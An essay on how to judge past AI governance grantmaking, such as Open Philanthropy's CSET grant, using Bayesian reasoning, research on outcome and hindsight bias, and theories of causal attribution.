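# How to judge AI governance strategies in hindsight

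## What is being judged, and the questions a verdict must answer

AI governance covers the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Since about 2018, a fairly small set of researchers, funders and organisations has worked on it mainly out of fear of catastrophes, such as AI systems escaping human control or great powers racing each other into war. They are usually called the AI safety community, and many have links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. They funded research, advised officials and helped people get government jobs, years before anyone could know whether this would work. Governments have since done things that some in the community had hoped for. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October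 2022, and the United Kingdom hosted an AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Judging AI governance strategies in hindsight means asking what we can learn from such events about the work that came before them.

Suppose a foundation gives a new think tank $10 million. The think tank publishes reports on computer chips, briefs officials, and loses two analysts to a ministry. Three years later the government adopts a policy that the think tank had favoured, and a trustee of the foundation asks whether the grant worked. The programme officer says yes and points to the policy. That may be right, but the policy alone does not establish it. The ministry may have had a draft before the think tank opened. The policy may do harm. Even if the think tank brought the policy about and it does good, the foundation may have made a foolish grant and been lucky.

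A *theory of impact* is a stated chain of steps by which someone expects work to lead to a better outcome. In this case, a foundation pays analysts, who inform officials, who then make different decisions that reduce a danger. A *bet* is a decision to spend money or effort on a theory of impact whose success is uncertain. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the work. *Attribution* means assigning an outcome, or a share of it, to particular actors. The last two are easy to confuse, but someone who knew for certain that the policy would never have passed without the think tank would still have to decide how much credit belongs to the analysts, the foundation, and the minister who signed it.

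### Theories of impact from 2018 to 2020

A verdict must establish what people in the field said they expected before the events. Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), laid out a research agenda in *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), one of the field's founding documents. His reason for it was that the extreme risks of AI are externalities, meaning that much of the harm would fall on people other than those who cause it, across borders and generations. He thought the right institutions were "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for handling these risks. He asked readers to imagine that, a year from then, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push would give it superhuman capabilities in strategic fields within 6 to 24 months. Somebody would have to tell the laboratory and the governments around it what to do, and research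 done beforehand would give them something to say.

The agenda's dated forecasts are about the technology. Dafoe put the chance of radically transformative AI at about 10% within a decade and about 25% within two, but he took these figures from a survey of AI researchers and warned that they were not especially reliable. He gave no date or probability for any policy, and he deliberately did not say which research should come first. It would have counted against the agenda if leaders had ignored all such research, but it is hard to think of any other event since 2018 that could have.

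*AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (Dafoe 2020) describes a two-stage path from research to impact. First, research produces "assets". Later, these help a chief executive, a general or a head of state make a very important decision well. The assets include technical solutions and insights, as well as competent advisers, their connections, and the standing that gets them a hearing. Dafoe contrasts this with a "product model", in which the value of research lies mainly in its written answers, and guesses that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written product.

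He also predicted that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail", though the people who tried to write one would learn from it. He drew an analogy with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. But the outcome of the attempt at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the quirks of a few powerful men, and an early plan could not have accounted for any of these.

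This theory rules out a little more than the agenda did. It has failed if nobody from the field is involved when the big decisions are made. But Dafoe named no decision and no date, and the 80% figure makes checking harder. If most of the influence comes through people's competence and reputation, a government paper that cites none of the field's research is weak evidence against the theory. At the time, an organisation could report its stock of assets. GovAI's annual report for 2020 lists a core team of nine researchers, 21 affiliates and collaborators, two major reports and 15 academic publications. Those figures measure the first stage of Dafoe's model but not the second, the decisions. GovAI's *Emerging Institutions for AI Governance*, a review of the same year, describes much of the work as preparation for a "constitutional moment", a chance to create institutions that last. People can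 argue indefinitely about whether a particular summit or statute was such a moment.

The closest real counterpart to the imaginary $10 million grant is Open Philanthropy's grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, was CSET's main backer. Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, announced the launch on its behalf on 28 February 2019. The grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, records $55 million over five years. It argues that if AI kept progressing quickly, demands for government action would become more frequent, and that such action could make AI much safer or much more dangerous, depending on details nobody could yet foresee.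 Good advice would therefore be very valuable. CSET would track technology abroad, write and brief for policymakers, and prepare people for key policy jobs. Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, would lead it.

Parts of this are testable. Demands for government action on AI have plainly become more frequent, but they would have done so without CSET, so the forecast tests the funder's foresight and not the think tank's effect. An outsider can count former CSET staff in government posts. The page also lists Matheny's departure as grounds to reconsider support. But it gives no way to measure the central claim that better-informed officials would make decisions that lower the risk. Open Philanthropy called the grant "an excellent bet" within its "hits-based" approach, which accepts many failures in exchange for a few very large successes, but gave no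 probability of success.

One risk listed on the same page is that CSET could draw attention to AI and security and so bring on harmful, premature regulation. The funder also complains there that national security officials care too much about technological superiority, which it regards as different from security. So a tough new rule meant to keep America ahead could count, by the funder's own reasoning, as either the grant's great success or the harm the funder feared.

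CSET also shows how soon attribution becomes complicated. Open Philanthropy recommended a further $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, bringing its total to about $102 million. The renewals are evidence that the funder still believed in the centre, but not that the centre had an effect. Open Philanthropy was not the only funder, either. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $2 million in November 2019 for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Anyone who credits CSET with a policy still has to divide that credit among its funders.

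Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy, described the wider portfolio in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), which begins with a success from another field. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the nuclear weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. Carnegie's president arranged a meeting where Ash Carter and his co-authors presented their report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced the Nunn-Lugar Act later that year. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators.

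Even in this case, one of the clearest examples of philanthropy changing policy, it is unclear what would have happened without the report. One of Muehlhauser's footnotes quotes a later account by Carter and William Perry, according to which Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. The report may still have mattered a great deal, perhaps by shaping the scheme or winning votes for it.

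Muehlhauser acknowledged that he could predict little about AI. He had no concrete list of "intermediate goals" because his views on them were still shifting. These goals are nearer-term changes that would make a good long-run outcome more likely. For example, tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. He used the term "sign uncertainty" for this doubt about whether achieving a goal would help or hurt.

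If achieving a grant's goal might do harm, the grant's expected value can fall sharply. Muehlhauser imagined a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of no effect and a 40% chance of 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If the grant is just as likely to achieve its goal, but success has a one-in-four chance of doing 100 units of harm instead, the expected value falls to (0.3 × 100) − (0.1 × 100) = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000. If success is equally likely to do harm or good, the expected value is zero, however likely the grantee is to achieve its goal.

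Open Philanthropy therefore favoured research into which goals were worth pursuing, work towards the few goals it trusted (such as better ways to check whether advanced AI systems are safe), training for promising people, and advice to governments, including CSET's. Muehlhauser accepted that this work might never produce anything to match Nunn-Lugar. The strategy can be tested only across the whole portfolio, because one failed grant does not refute it and one success does little to confirm it unless somebody also counts the failures.

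There was a respectable reason for this vagueness. Dafoe and Muehlhauser both argued that nobody could know in 2020 which decisions would matter, and a precise forecast might have had no basis. But when a theory has no specific target, people can choose one after the event, and almost any large policy on AI will then look like a success. Dafoe's 2020 essay, the CSET grant page and Muehlhauser's account do not set chip export controls or an international summit as a goal. The closest mention is in Muehlhauser's account, which lists analyses of the semiconductor supply chain among work he found helpful. A forecast such as "40% that by the end of 2023 at least five former CSET staff hold senior posts with authority over AI policy" would have been easy to write and check, though it would have measured only an intermediate step in the causal chain.

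### Four questions, and how their answers come apart

The trustee's "did it work?" contains at least four questions:

- **Did the hoped-for event happen?** This is the easy one if somebody wrote the hope down beforehand, and slippery if not.
- **Did the work cause it?** The answer depends on the counterfactual, which nobody can observe. A funder's phrasing often leaves it open. Open Philanthropy, looking back on 2023, wrote that its funding had played a "(sometimes modest) role" in some of the year's most important developments. That can be perfectly true of a development that would have happened anyway.
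- **Was the event good?** Muehlhauser's sign uncertainty does not vanish on the day a policy passes. It may take years to shrink, and people with different fears about AI will weigh the same effects differently.
- **Was the bet sound, given what the funder could have known at the time?** This turns on the odds, the stakes, the price and the alternatives as they stood when the money went out.

In one version of the $10 million grant, the government adopted the policy, so the event happened. The archives later showed that the ministry had settled on the policy before the think tank published anything, so the think tank's work did not cause it. The policy led a rival country to build its own industry sooner and with fewer safeguards, so it was bad. The bet was still sound, because when the foundation made the grant it had good reason to think that the ministry was undecided and that the policy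 would help, and there was no better use of the money available. A programme officer who points to the policy has answered only the first question. A critic who points to the rival's new industry has answered only the third, and has no case against the officer's judgement until he shows that the foundation should have foreseen that result.

The reverse is also possible. A foundation might back a lobbyist on a whim, with no idea what she will propose. She might single-handedly win a law that saves lives, but nobody should copy the way the foundation chose to back her.

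People often mix in a further question, whether the AI safety community was right about AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) argued that early sceptics within effective altruism, including himself, had been too quick to dismiss radical predictions about AI. That helps in judging whether the bets were sound, since a grant premised on rapid progress looks better if there was good reason to expect it. It doesn't help establish whether the people who made the predictions changed what any government did.

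### Why the answers matter in 2026

Far larger sums now depend on how donors read this record. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the listing, a plan to put 5% of the shares into a public benefit fund, and a commitment by the seven co-founders to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014.

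These figures are uncertain. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish business report, notes that the pledges are voluntary and revocable and that the shares fell below their listing price within days. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until the spring of 2027. Global health and animal charities also hope for the money, and nobody knows what share will go to AI governance.

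The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, has a stake in that company valued at about $130 billion. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the foundation promised $1 billion in grants over the following year. It had given $7.6 million in 2024. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists "AI resilience" among the foundation's core concerns, but the foundation describes that programme as support for practical technical solutions, which may leave little money for think tanks and policy advice.

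Many of the new donors will probably learn about past governance work from people who took part in it or were paid by its funders. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that effective altruism will have an outsized influence on where the Anthropic money goes, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder. Such a donor might have to decide whether to fund another centre like CSET. The OpenAI Foundation's one-year pledge alone would cover CSET's original five-year grant eighteen times. If the donor takes the chip controls as proof that CSET worked, but the controls would have come anyway, the money may achieve very little. Writing off policy research because some grant had nothing to show after three years could be as big a mistake.

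## How much an outcome should count, and how much people let it count

A donor who reads the record of past grants has to decide how far each success or failure should change her mind. Probability theory sets a standard for this, and psychologists have measured how far people stray from it. The standard is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Someone who thinks there is one chance in five that a bet was good holds odds of 1:4. Once she learns how the bet turned out, her odds should become

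new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

### What one success or failure is worth

In a hypothetical example, good and bad policy grants cost the same and would have the same benefit if they worked, but good ones work 10% of the time and bad ones 2%. A trustee who thinks a grant is equally likely to be either kind starts with odds of 1:1. If the grant works, she should multiply those odds by 0.10/0.02 = 5, which raises her confidence that it was good from 50% to 83%. If it fails, she should multiply them by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, which lowers her confidence to 48%.

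One failure is almost no evidence here, because both kinds of grant nearly always fail. It takes about eight independent failures in a row to halve the odds, and about nineteen to offset a single success. "Hits-based" giving relies on this arithmetic, and a trustee who shuts down such a programme after two or three failures is reacting to noise.

A failure counts for more when someone claimed a high chance of success. Suppose a grantee claims a 60% chance, and bad grants of the same type succeed 20% of the time. A single failure then multiplies the odds that the grant was good by 0.40/0.80 = 0.5. Failures can therefore quickly discredit a funder who claims high chances, while one who claims low chances can fail for years without losing much credibility. That is fair if the chances really were low, but it also protects a funder whose grants are bad.

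So far, "works" has meant that the grant caused the policy, but a trustee usually sees only whether the policy was adopted. If there was a 50% chance that the government would have adopted it anyway, the probability of seeing the policy is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.10) = 0.55 after a good grant and 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.02) = 0.51 after a bad one. The likelihood ratio for a success therefore drops from 5 to 1.08. The ratio for a failure doesn't change, because there is no policy only if the grant failed and the government did not act by itself, and the government's chance of not acting is the same after either grant.

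| Chance of success, good bet against bad bet | Success multiplies the odds by | Failure multiplies the odds by | Failures that halve the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% against 2% | 5 | 0.92 | about 8 |
| 20% against 10% | 2 | 0.89 | about 6 |
| 60% against 20% | 3 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10% against 2%, where the policy has a 50% chance of coming anyway | 1.08 | 0.92 | about 8 |

People also choose which outcomes to talk about. Suppose a field makes 100 grants. If they are bad grants, each with a 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If they are good grants, each with a 10% chance, it is almost 100%. Someone who learns only that the field has had a success should therefore multiply her odds that the grants were good by about 1.15. The full count could move her much further the other way, because exactly two successes are about 170 times more probable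 if the grants were bad. The chip export controls and the AI Safety Summit drew attention because they happened. Until somebody counts the efforts that failed, they are much closer to evidence of "at least one success" than to a success rate.

### How many bets it takes to tell a good funder from a bad one

Suppose a donor wants to know whether a funder's bets succeed 20% of the time or only 10%. She can set a pass mark that a 10% funder would reach by luck at most 5% of the time, and then ask for enough bets that a 20% funder would reach it at least 80% of the time. The usual approximation gives

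n = [(1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 69

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Successes come in whole numbers, so the exact answer is somewhat higher: 78 bets, with a pass mark of 13 successes. If she wants to compare two funders and knows neither one's success rate, she needs nearly 160 bets from each.

She still learns a little from fewer bets. A funder whose bets succeed 20% of the time should expect four successes in twenty. That result multiplies the odds that the funder's success rate is 20% rather than 10% by 2⁴ × (0.8/0.9)¹⁶, or about 2.4.

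All of this assumes that the bets are independent, but bets on AI policy are correlated. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, politicians in many countries soon wanted advice about AI. If five grants succeeded in the following year and each success is worth a factor of 5, together they multiply the odds by 3,125. But if all five depended on the same surge of attention, they may be worth no more than one success. A common correction divides the number of bets by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of bets in each correlated group and r is the correlation between them. Seventy bets in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, count as 70/5.5, or about 13 independent bets. The correction also protects funders from too much blame, because a change of government can make a dozen grants fail at once without the funder having made a dozen errors of judgement.

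Very few AI governance funders, if any, can have made 78 independent bets whose results are now known. So a donor cannot expect to tell from success rates alone which funders chose well, and will also have to look at the reasoning behind individual grants.

### When an outcome is fair evidence about a decision

There is an old argument that outcomes should not count when we judge a decision, because the soundness of a bet depends only on the odds and the stakes at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, accept this argument but explain where it stops applying. They distinguish between information that only the decider has, information that only the judge has, and information that both have. A judge who knows everything the decider knew learns nothing about the decision from the outcome, but one who knows less can use the outcome as a clue to the missing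 information.

Suppose an outsider sees a foundation fund a think tank but does not know that a minister has privately asked the foundation for this kind of help. When the policy passes, she should think it more likely that the foundation had some such reason for confidence. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. A programme officer who wants his budget renewed has at least a motive to remember his reasons as better than they were.

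A judge can also learn from outcomes about the odds of similar bets in future. Someone who draws a red card from a deck of unknown composition learns a little about the deck, but she would learn nothing if she knew it was an ordinary deck and put each card back after drawing it. In 2019 nobody knew the odds of bets on AI governance, so funders were right to revise their estimates of those odds as results came in. A good result did not, however, make the earlier decision to fund the work any wiser.

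Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, returned to the question of when people are justified in judging this way. Raanan Lipshitz (1995), whose own experiments had used military decisions, disagreed with them in *Judgment by Outcomes*. He wrote that they had criticised earlier research for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias, and that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". This is the fallacy of reasoning that if A leads to B, and B has happened, then A must be true. In the probabilistic version, someone concludes that a decision was bad because its result was bad and bad decisions often lead to bad results.

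A bad result doesn't prove that a decision was bad, but it is some evidence of it if bad decisions produce bad results more often than good decisions do. The likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. Failure is very weak evidence of a bad decision in the example of the 10% and 2% grants, and fairly strong evidence in the example of the 60% promise.

Two people can therefore reasonably give the same outcome different weight. The foundation's staff can see from the file what they knew when they made the grant, so the outcome should hardly affect their view of that decision. A journalist without the file has more reason to take the outcome into account.

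### The experiments on outcome bias

*Outcome bias* means rating a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decider could know when making it. To show that people have this bias, an experimenter has to remove the legitimate reasons for looking at outcomes. Baron and Hershey removed them by giving participants all the relevant probabilities and telling them that the decider had known no more.

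In the first experiment in "Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation", 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher for the successful version. The same students saw both versions, some way apart, and gave identical ratings in 46% of pairs, often because they remembered their first answer. When the ratings differed, the successful version usually got the higher one.

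The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the story said. A third experiment, with 40 people, avoided this problem by using gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where nobody can have inside knowledge. In one, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Across four such gambles, the bias averaged about 10 points. Participants also rated a man's choice of the safe money about 5 points higher if they learned that the gamble would have lost than if they learned that it would have won.

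The last experiment comes closest to a funder's decision about whether to renew a grant. Each of 111 students in a class imagined that a fellow student would pick a deck of cards for the two of them, and that each would win $20 if the next card was red. One deck was half red and half black, and the other was a mystery. The fellow student picked twice, using each deck once, and either won both times or lost both times. The participants then said how willing they were to let the same student pick for them again. When the student had started with the mystery deck and won, 13 participants became more willing and one became less willing. When the student had started with the mystery deck and lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

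The loser had reasoned better. Both players left the mystery deck, but the loser had drawn a black card from it, which is a reason to leave, while the winner had drawn a red card, which is a reason to stay. The outcome was therefore misleading, and most participants who changed their minds shifted towards the winner, the worse decision-maker.

These samples are small, but the main result has held up in a much larger one. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered study in which 692 people online judged the bypass case. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. Physicians who chose the operation received an average rating of 1.81 when it succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. For patients who made the choice themselves, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages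 divided by the typical spread of individual answers, was 1.10 for physicians and 0.77 for patients. By the usual conventions, anything above 0.8 is large. In the original experiment, where everyone saw both versions, the values for the same case were 0.53 and 0.21.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first 20 students whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no. The bias still appeared, even in four who were sure they had ignored the outcome. In the replication's online sample, only 44 of about 700 people said that outcomes should not count, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Most of these people either had a different rule or used "a good decision" to mean one that turned out well, so they were not breaking a rule they accepted. The 44 who rejected the use of outcomes still favoured the successful decision (*d* = 0.64), but with so few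 people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1.

A procedure that keeps luck out of the judgment may appeal to a foundation trustee who agrees that luck should not count, but a trustee who believes that results are what matter will see it as an excuse for failure.

Aiyer and colleagues used one medical story. No group read it without learning the outcome, so their data can't show whether success raises the rating, failure lowers it, or both. The average rating after a failure was above zero, so people who knew the operation had failed still leaned towards calling the decision to operate correct.

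### Coaches who barely win and barely lose

Professional coaches, unlike students and online volunteers, have something at stake, and they judge their own decisions every week. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2011) describes outcome bias as a specific error in applying Bayes' rule. In its model, a coach has two game plans and doesn't know which one suits his team. After each game, he should multiply his odds that the plan he used is the right one by the likelihood ratio of the points margin, which contains all the relevant information from the game. A biased coach also multiplies the odds by an extra factor after a win and divides them by it after a loss, even though the margin already shows who won.

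If the factor is 1.5 and a very close game would leave an unbiased coach 50% confident in his plan, a one-point win leaves the biased coach 60% confident and a one-point loss leaves him at 40%. He keeps the plan after the win and drops it after the loss, although the evidence is nearly identical.

The three economists first looked for this jump in American football, using 5,661 games over 25 seasons. A team's passing rate was more than twice as persistent from one game to the next after a win as after a loss, and the gap remained when the result was narrow. Coaches changed their attacking plan even when the defence had been at fault. Stronger teams showed less of the bias.

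The published version of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* studied basketball coaches. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price explains that he and his colleagues used more than 20,000 games from the NBA, the main North American league, and found coaches 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Teams that lost by a point and teams that won by a point had almost the same record over the five games before and the five after, so coaches could learn almost nothing from the result. Coaches also reacted to the other team's luck. They were about half a percentage point more likely to change their line-up if the opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, which a coach can hardly influence.

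BYU News' *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*, a release from the economists' university, reports a larger gap, with coaches changing the line-up a quarter of the time after narrow wins and a third of the time after narrow losses. The two accounts may define a close game differently, but both show more changes after narrow losses. *Replication* (2023) repeated the NBA analysis with the same result and found the pattern in women's professional basketball, college basketball and professional football, although it had weakened over time in some of them. In the economists' own model, these hasty changes lead to about one extra defeat per team per season.

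Policy work has narrow results too. Suppose that good bets bring a bill to a final vote 50% of the time and bad ones 10%, and that a bill that gets that far has a 20% chance of passing in either case. The overall success rates are then 10% and 2%, as before. A bill that loses the final vote multiplies the odds that the bet was good by 0.40/0.08 = 5, the same as a bill that passes. A bill that never reaches a vote multiplies them by 0.50/0.90, or about 0.56. A reviewer who records both as "failure" loses most of the evidence. In real cases the last step will depend partly on skill, so passing should count for somewhat more than losing narrowly, but a narrow loss should still be judged separately from a bill that never reaches a vote.

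### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight bias* is the belief, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was. It differs from outcome bias, though the two can occur together. A trustee who knows that a grant had a 10% chance of success, but thinks less of it because it failed, shows only outcome bias. If she also comes to believe that the grant never had more than a 1% chance, and condemns it for that reason, she shows hindsight bias too.

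*Hindsight bias*, an online reference article, describes a well-known experimental design in which students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Four groups were each told that a different ending was the true one: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. A fifth group was told no ending. All of them then said how likely they would have thought each ending if they had known only the background. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports that hearing an ending made it seem more likely in retrospect, whether or not it was true and whether or not it had been likely. Hearing an ending also changed which facts in the story people thought were relevant. The participants were largely unaware of these effects, and they overestimated both what they would have known without being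 told the ending and what others had known.

*Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review article, counts more than 800 papers on the effect, with evidence from labour disputes, terrorist attacks and medical diagnosis. Lefgren and colleagues summarise research on elections, in which voters stated on polling day what result they expected. When asked the next day what they had expected, they gave answers closer to the actual result.

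Attempts to repeat the classic 1975 experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues found the effect again with 890 participants in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021). The other two attempts failed, including a preregistered 2025 study by Seda and colleagues, who concluded that the experiment has low replicability. Chen and colleagues also repeated a related 1977 experiment, in which people judged the results of scientific studies. They found a moderate effect (*d* = 0.40) with 608 participants, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

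This evidence is weaker than the number of papers suggests, since a large literature can include many small studies that were published only because they found an effect. The range of settings studied makes it hard to believe there is no effect at all, but we don't know how large it is for judgements about AI policy.

Part of this effect also has an innocent explanation. Lefgren and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Dobbs (1991) on people who do not know the odds of an event. If such a person learns that the event happened, then by Bayes' rule she should raise her estimate of how likely it had been. Someone who had no idea in 2020 whether the United States would restrict chip exports to China should now think the chances were better than she would have guessed then. She makes a mistake if she raises her estimate too far, or if she assumes that a funder in 2020 could have known what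 she knows now.

Hindsight bias can skew judgments of past governance work in two opposite directions at once. If the export controls now seem inevitable, the people who bet on them look shrewd for backing something certain to happen. Their work also looks pointless, because the controls would have come anyway. The same person may well take the first view when admiring the community's foresight and the second when asked to fund more of its work.

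### What reduces these biases

Baron and Hershey conclude that understanding outcome bias is not enough to prevent it. Several of their participants admitted afterwards that they had let the outcome sway them and should not have. Warning people about hindsight bias also does little to reduce it.

Changing what the judge looks at seems more promising. Sezer and others (2016), cited by Aiyer and colleagues, found less outcome bias when they drew people's attention to the decider's intentions before asking for a rating. Baron and Hershey similarly recommend reconsidering a decision from the position of the person who made it, using only what that person knew. For a grant, this means reading the original case for it before reading about the results, and it works best if somebody wrote down the odds in advance.

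Another possible remedy is to consider a decision with both a good and a bad outcome. People who saw the bypass case with both endings often gave both the same rating, and the measured bias was smaller than among people who saw one ending. Aiyer and colleagues point out that comparisons between such different designs are shaky, and other things also changed between the two studies. Still, the remedy takes little effort to try. A reviewer could write one assessment of a grant as it turned out and another as if the policy had failed by a few votes, then check whether her opinion of the decision had changed.

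Experience may help a little. Aiyer and colleagues mention a finding that seniority weakens outcome bias, and coaches in some leagues have improved. But BYU News reports that every coach in the basketball sample showed the bias. These coaches get a result every few days and can lose their jobs over it, yet they still overreact to a single point. A grantmaker who waits five years for a result has far less chance to learn.

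### From patients and gambles to policy grants

*Prospective Outcome Bias* (Lewis and Simmons, 2019) lists studies that found outcome bias in judgements about ethics, business, finance, sport, public safety and the military, so foundation trustees are probably prone to it too. The bias also affects people's own later choices. Lefgren and colleagues describe an experiment by Ratner and Herbst (2005) in which most students picked the investment with the higher expected return. When they chose again, 23% of those who had been unlucky switched to the worse investment, compared with 2% of those who had been lucky. A funder who drops policy research after one disappointment, or doubles the budget after one law passes, could be making the same mistake.

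The size of the effect in one setting is not a reliable guide to its size in another. The same bypass case produced a *d* of 0.21 in one version and 1.10 in another, depending on who made the decision and how the experimenters ran the study. A reviewer therefore has no standard discount to apply to her opinion of a successful grant.

The experiments also differ from real grants in what the judge knows. In the bypass case, everyone knew that the risk of death was 8%. No one can look up the failure rate of think tanks, so a trustee has to estimate the odds, usually after she has learned the result. Hindsight bias can therefore distort her estimate, which Baron and Hershey deliberately prevented by stating the odds. Because she doesn't know the odds, she is also entitled to learn more from the outcome than their participants were. Any change in her opinion will be partly bias and partly correct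 inference, and no one can tell how much is due to each from the change alone.

Grantmakers also judge their own work and that of friends, and they have careers and reputations to protect. Baron and Hershey did not test how people rate their own decisions, but they expected that some would become smug about good luck and others would blame themselves for bad luck. A funder could also take credit for successes and blame failures on long odds. The 10% and 2% arithmetic makes that defence plausible, which is another reason to ask for the odds before the result is known.

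Finally, people in the experiments knew whether the patient had lived or died and that the operation was responsible. A trustee looking at a new export rule does not know whether her grant contributed to it. If it did not, the grant had no success for her to overrate, even though she wanted the rule.

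## What it means to have caused a policy, and how credit can be divided

Before the trustee can find out whether her grant contributed to the export rule, she has to decide what would count as contributing. Most people would reach for a test that lawyers use. The grant was a *but-for cause* of the rule if the rule would not have happened without it. The same comparison gives the size of the effect:

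counterfactual impact = value of the world with the grant − value of the world without it

This test works well when one person acts alone. But a policy usually needs many people, and then the test can assign far too much credit in total, or none at all.

### When the claims add up to 300%, or to nothing

Suppose a new rule needs a think tank to draft it, an official to champion it and a senator to find the money. If any one of them had not acted, there would be no rule. Each is therefore a but-for cause of the whole rule and can truthfully claim full credit, so their claims add up to 300%. An online essay, *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, gives the example of a debater who wins by two judges' votes to one. The debater and both judges in the majority are each responsible for the entire victory.

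A foundation overcounts when it adds such claims together. If it paid one grantee to draft the rule, another to win over the official and a third to win over the senator, each can truthfully report one rule, and the foundation will count three in its annual report although only one was passed.

Now suppose two think tanks, working separately, each send the ministry a proposal good enough to act on. If either had sent nothing, the ministry would have used the other's proposal. Neither think tank is a but-for cause of the policy, although there would have been no policy if both had sent nothing. A reviewer who examines the grant to each think tank separately will conclude that both grants were wasted.

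Some of this trouble goes away if the reviewer imagines removing something larger. If one foundation paid for both think tanks, and nobody else would have, then there would have been no policy without the foundation, so it made a difference even though neither think tank did on its own. The same could be true of the AI safety community as a whole. But this doesn't help a donor who has to choose between the two think tanks.

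### Repairs from the theory of causation

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl have proposed a definition of cause that copes with redundant causes. In Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, and in several later revisions, the basic idea is that a cause need not make a difference in the circumstances as they were. It is enough that it would make a difference if some of those circumstances changed. Roughly, an event is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

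1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. We can set some other facts, perhaps differently from how they were, so that the outcome happens with the event and fails without it. With the event, the outcome must still happen when we put any of the steps between them back to how they actually went.
3. The event has no superfluous parts.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* explains the second condition with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy, and she fails the but-for test. But if we suppose that Billy doesn't throw, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so she is a cause. The same reasoning doesn't make Billy a cause, because his rock never hit the bottle. If we suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, and then restore the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, the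 bottle stays whole even though he threw.

The ministry's case could be similar. Suppose an official reads think tank A's memo, acts on it, and never opens an equally good memo from think tank B. The but-for test gives the same result for A and B, but under this definition only A is a cause.

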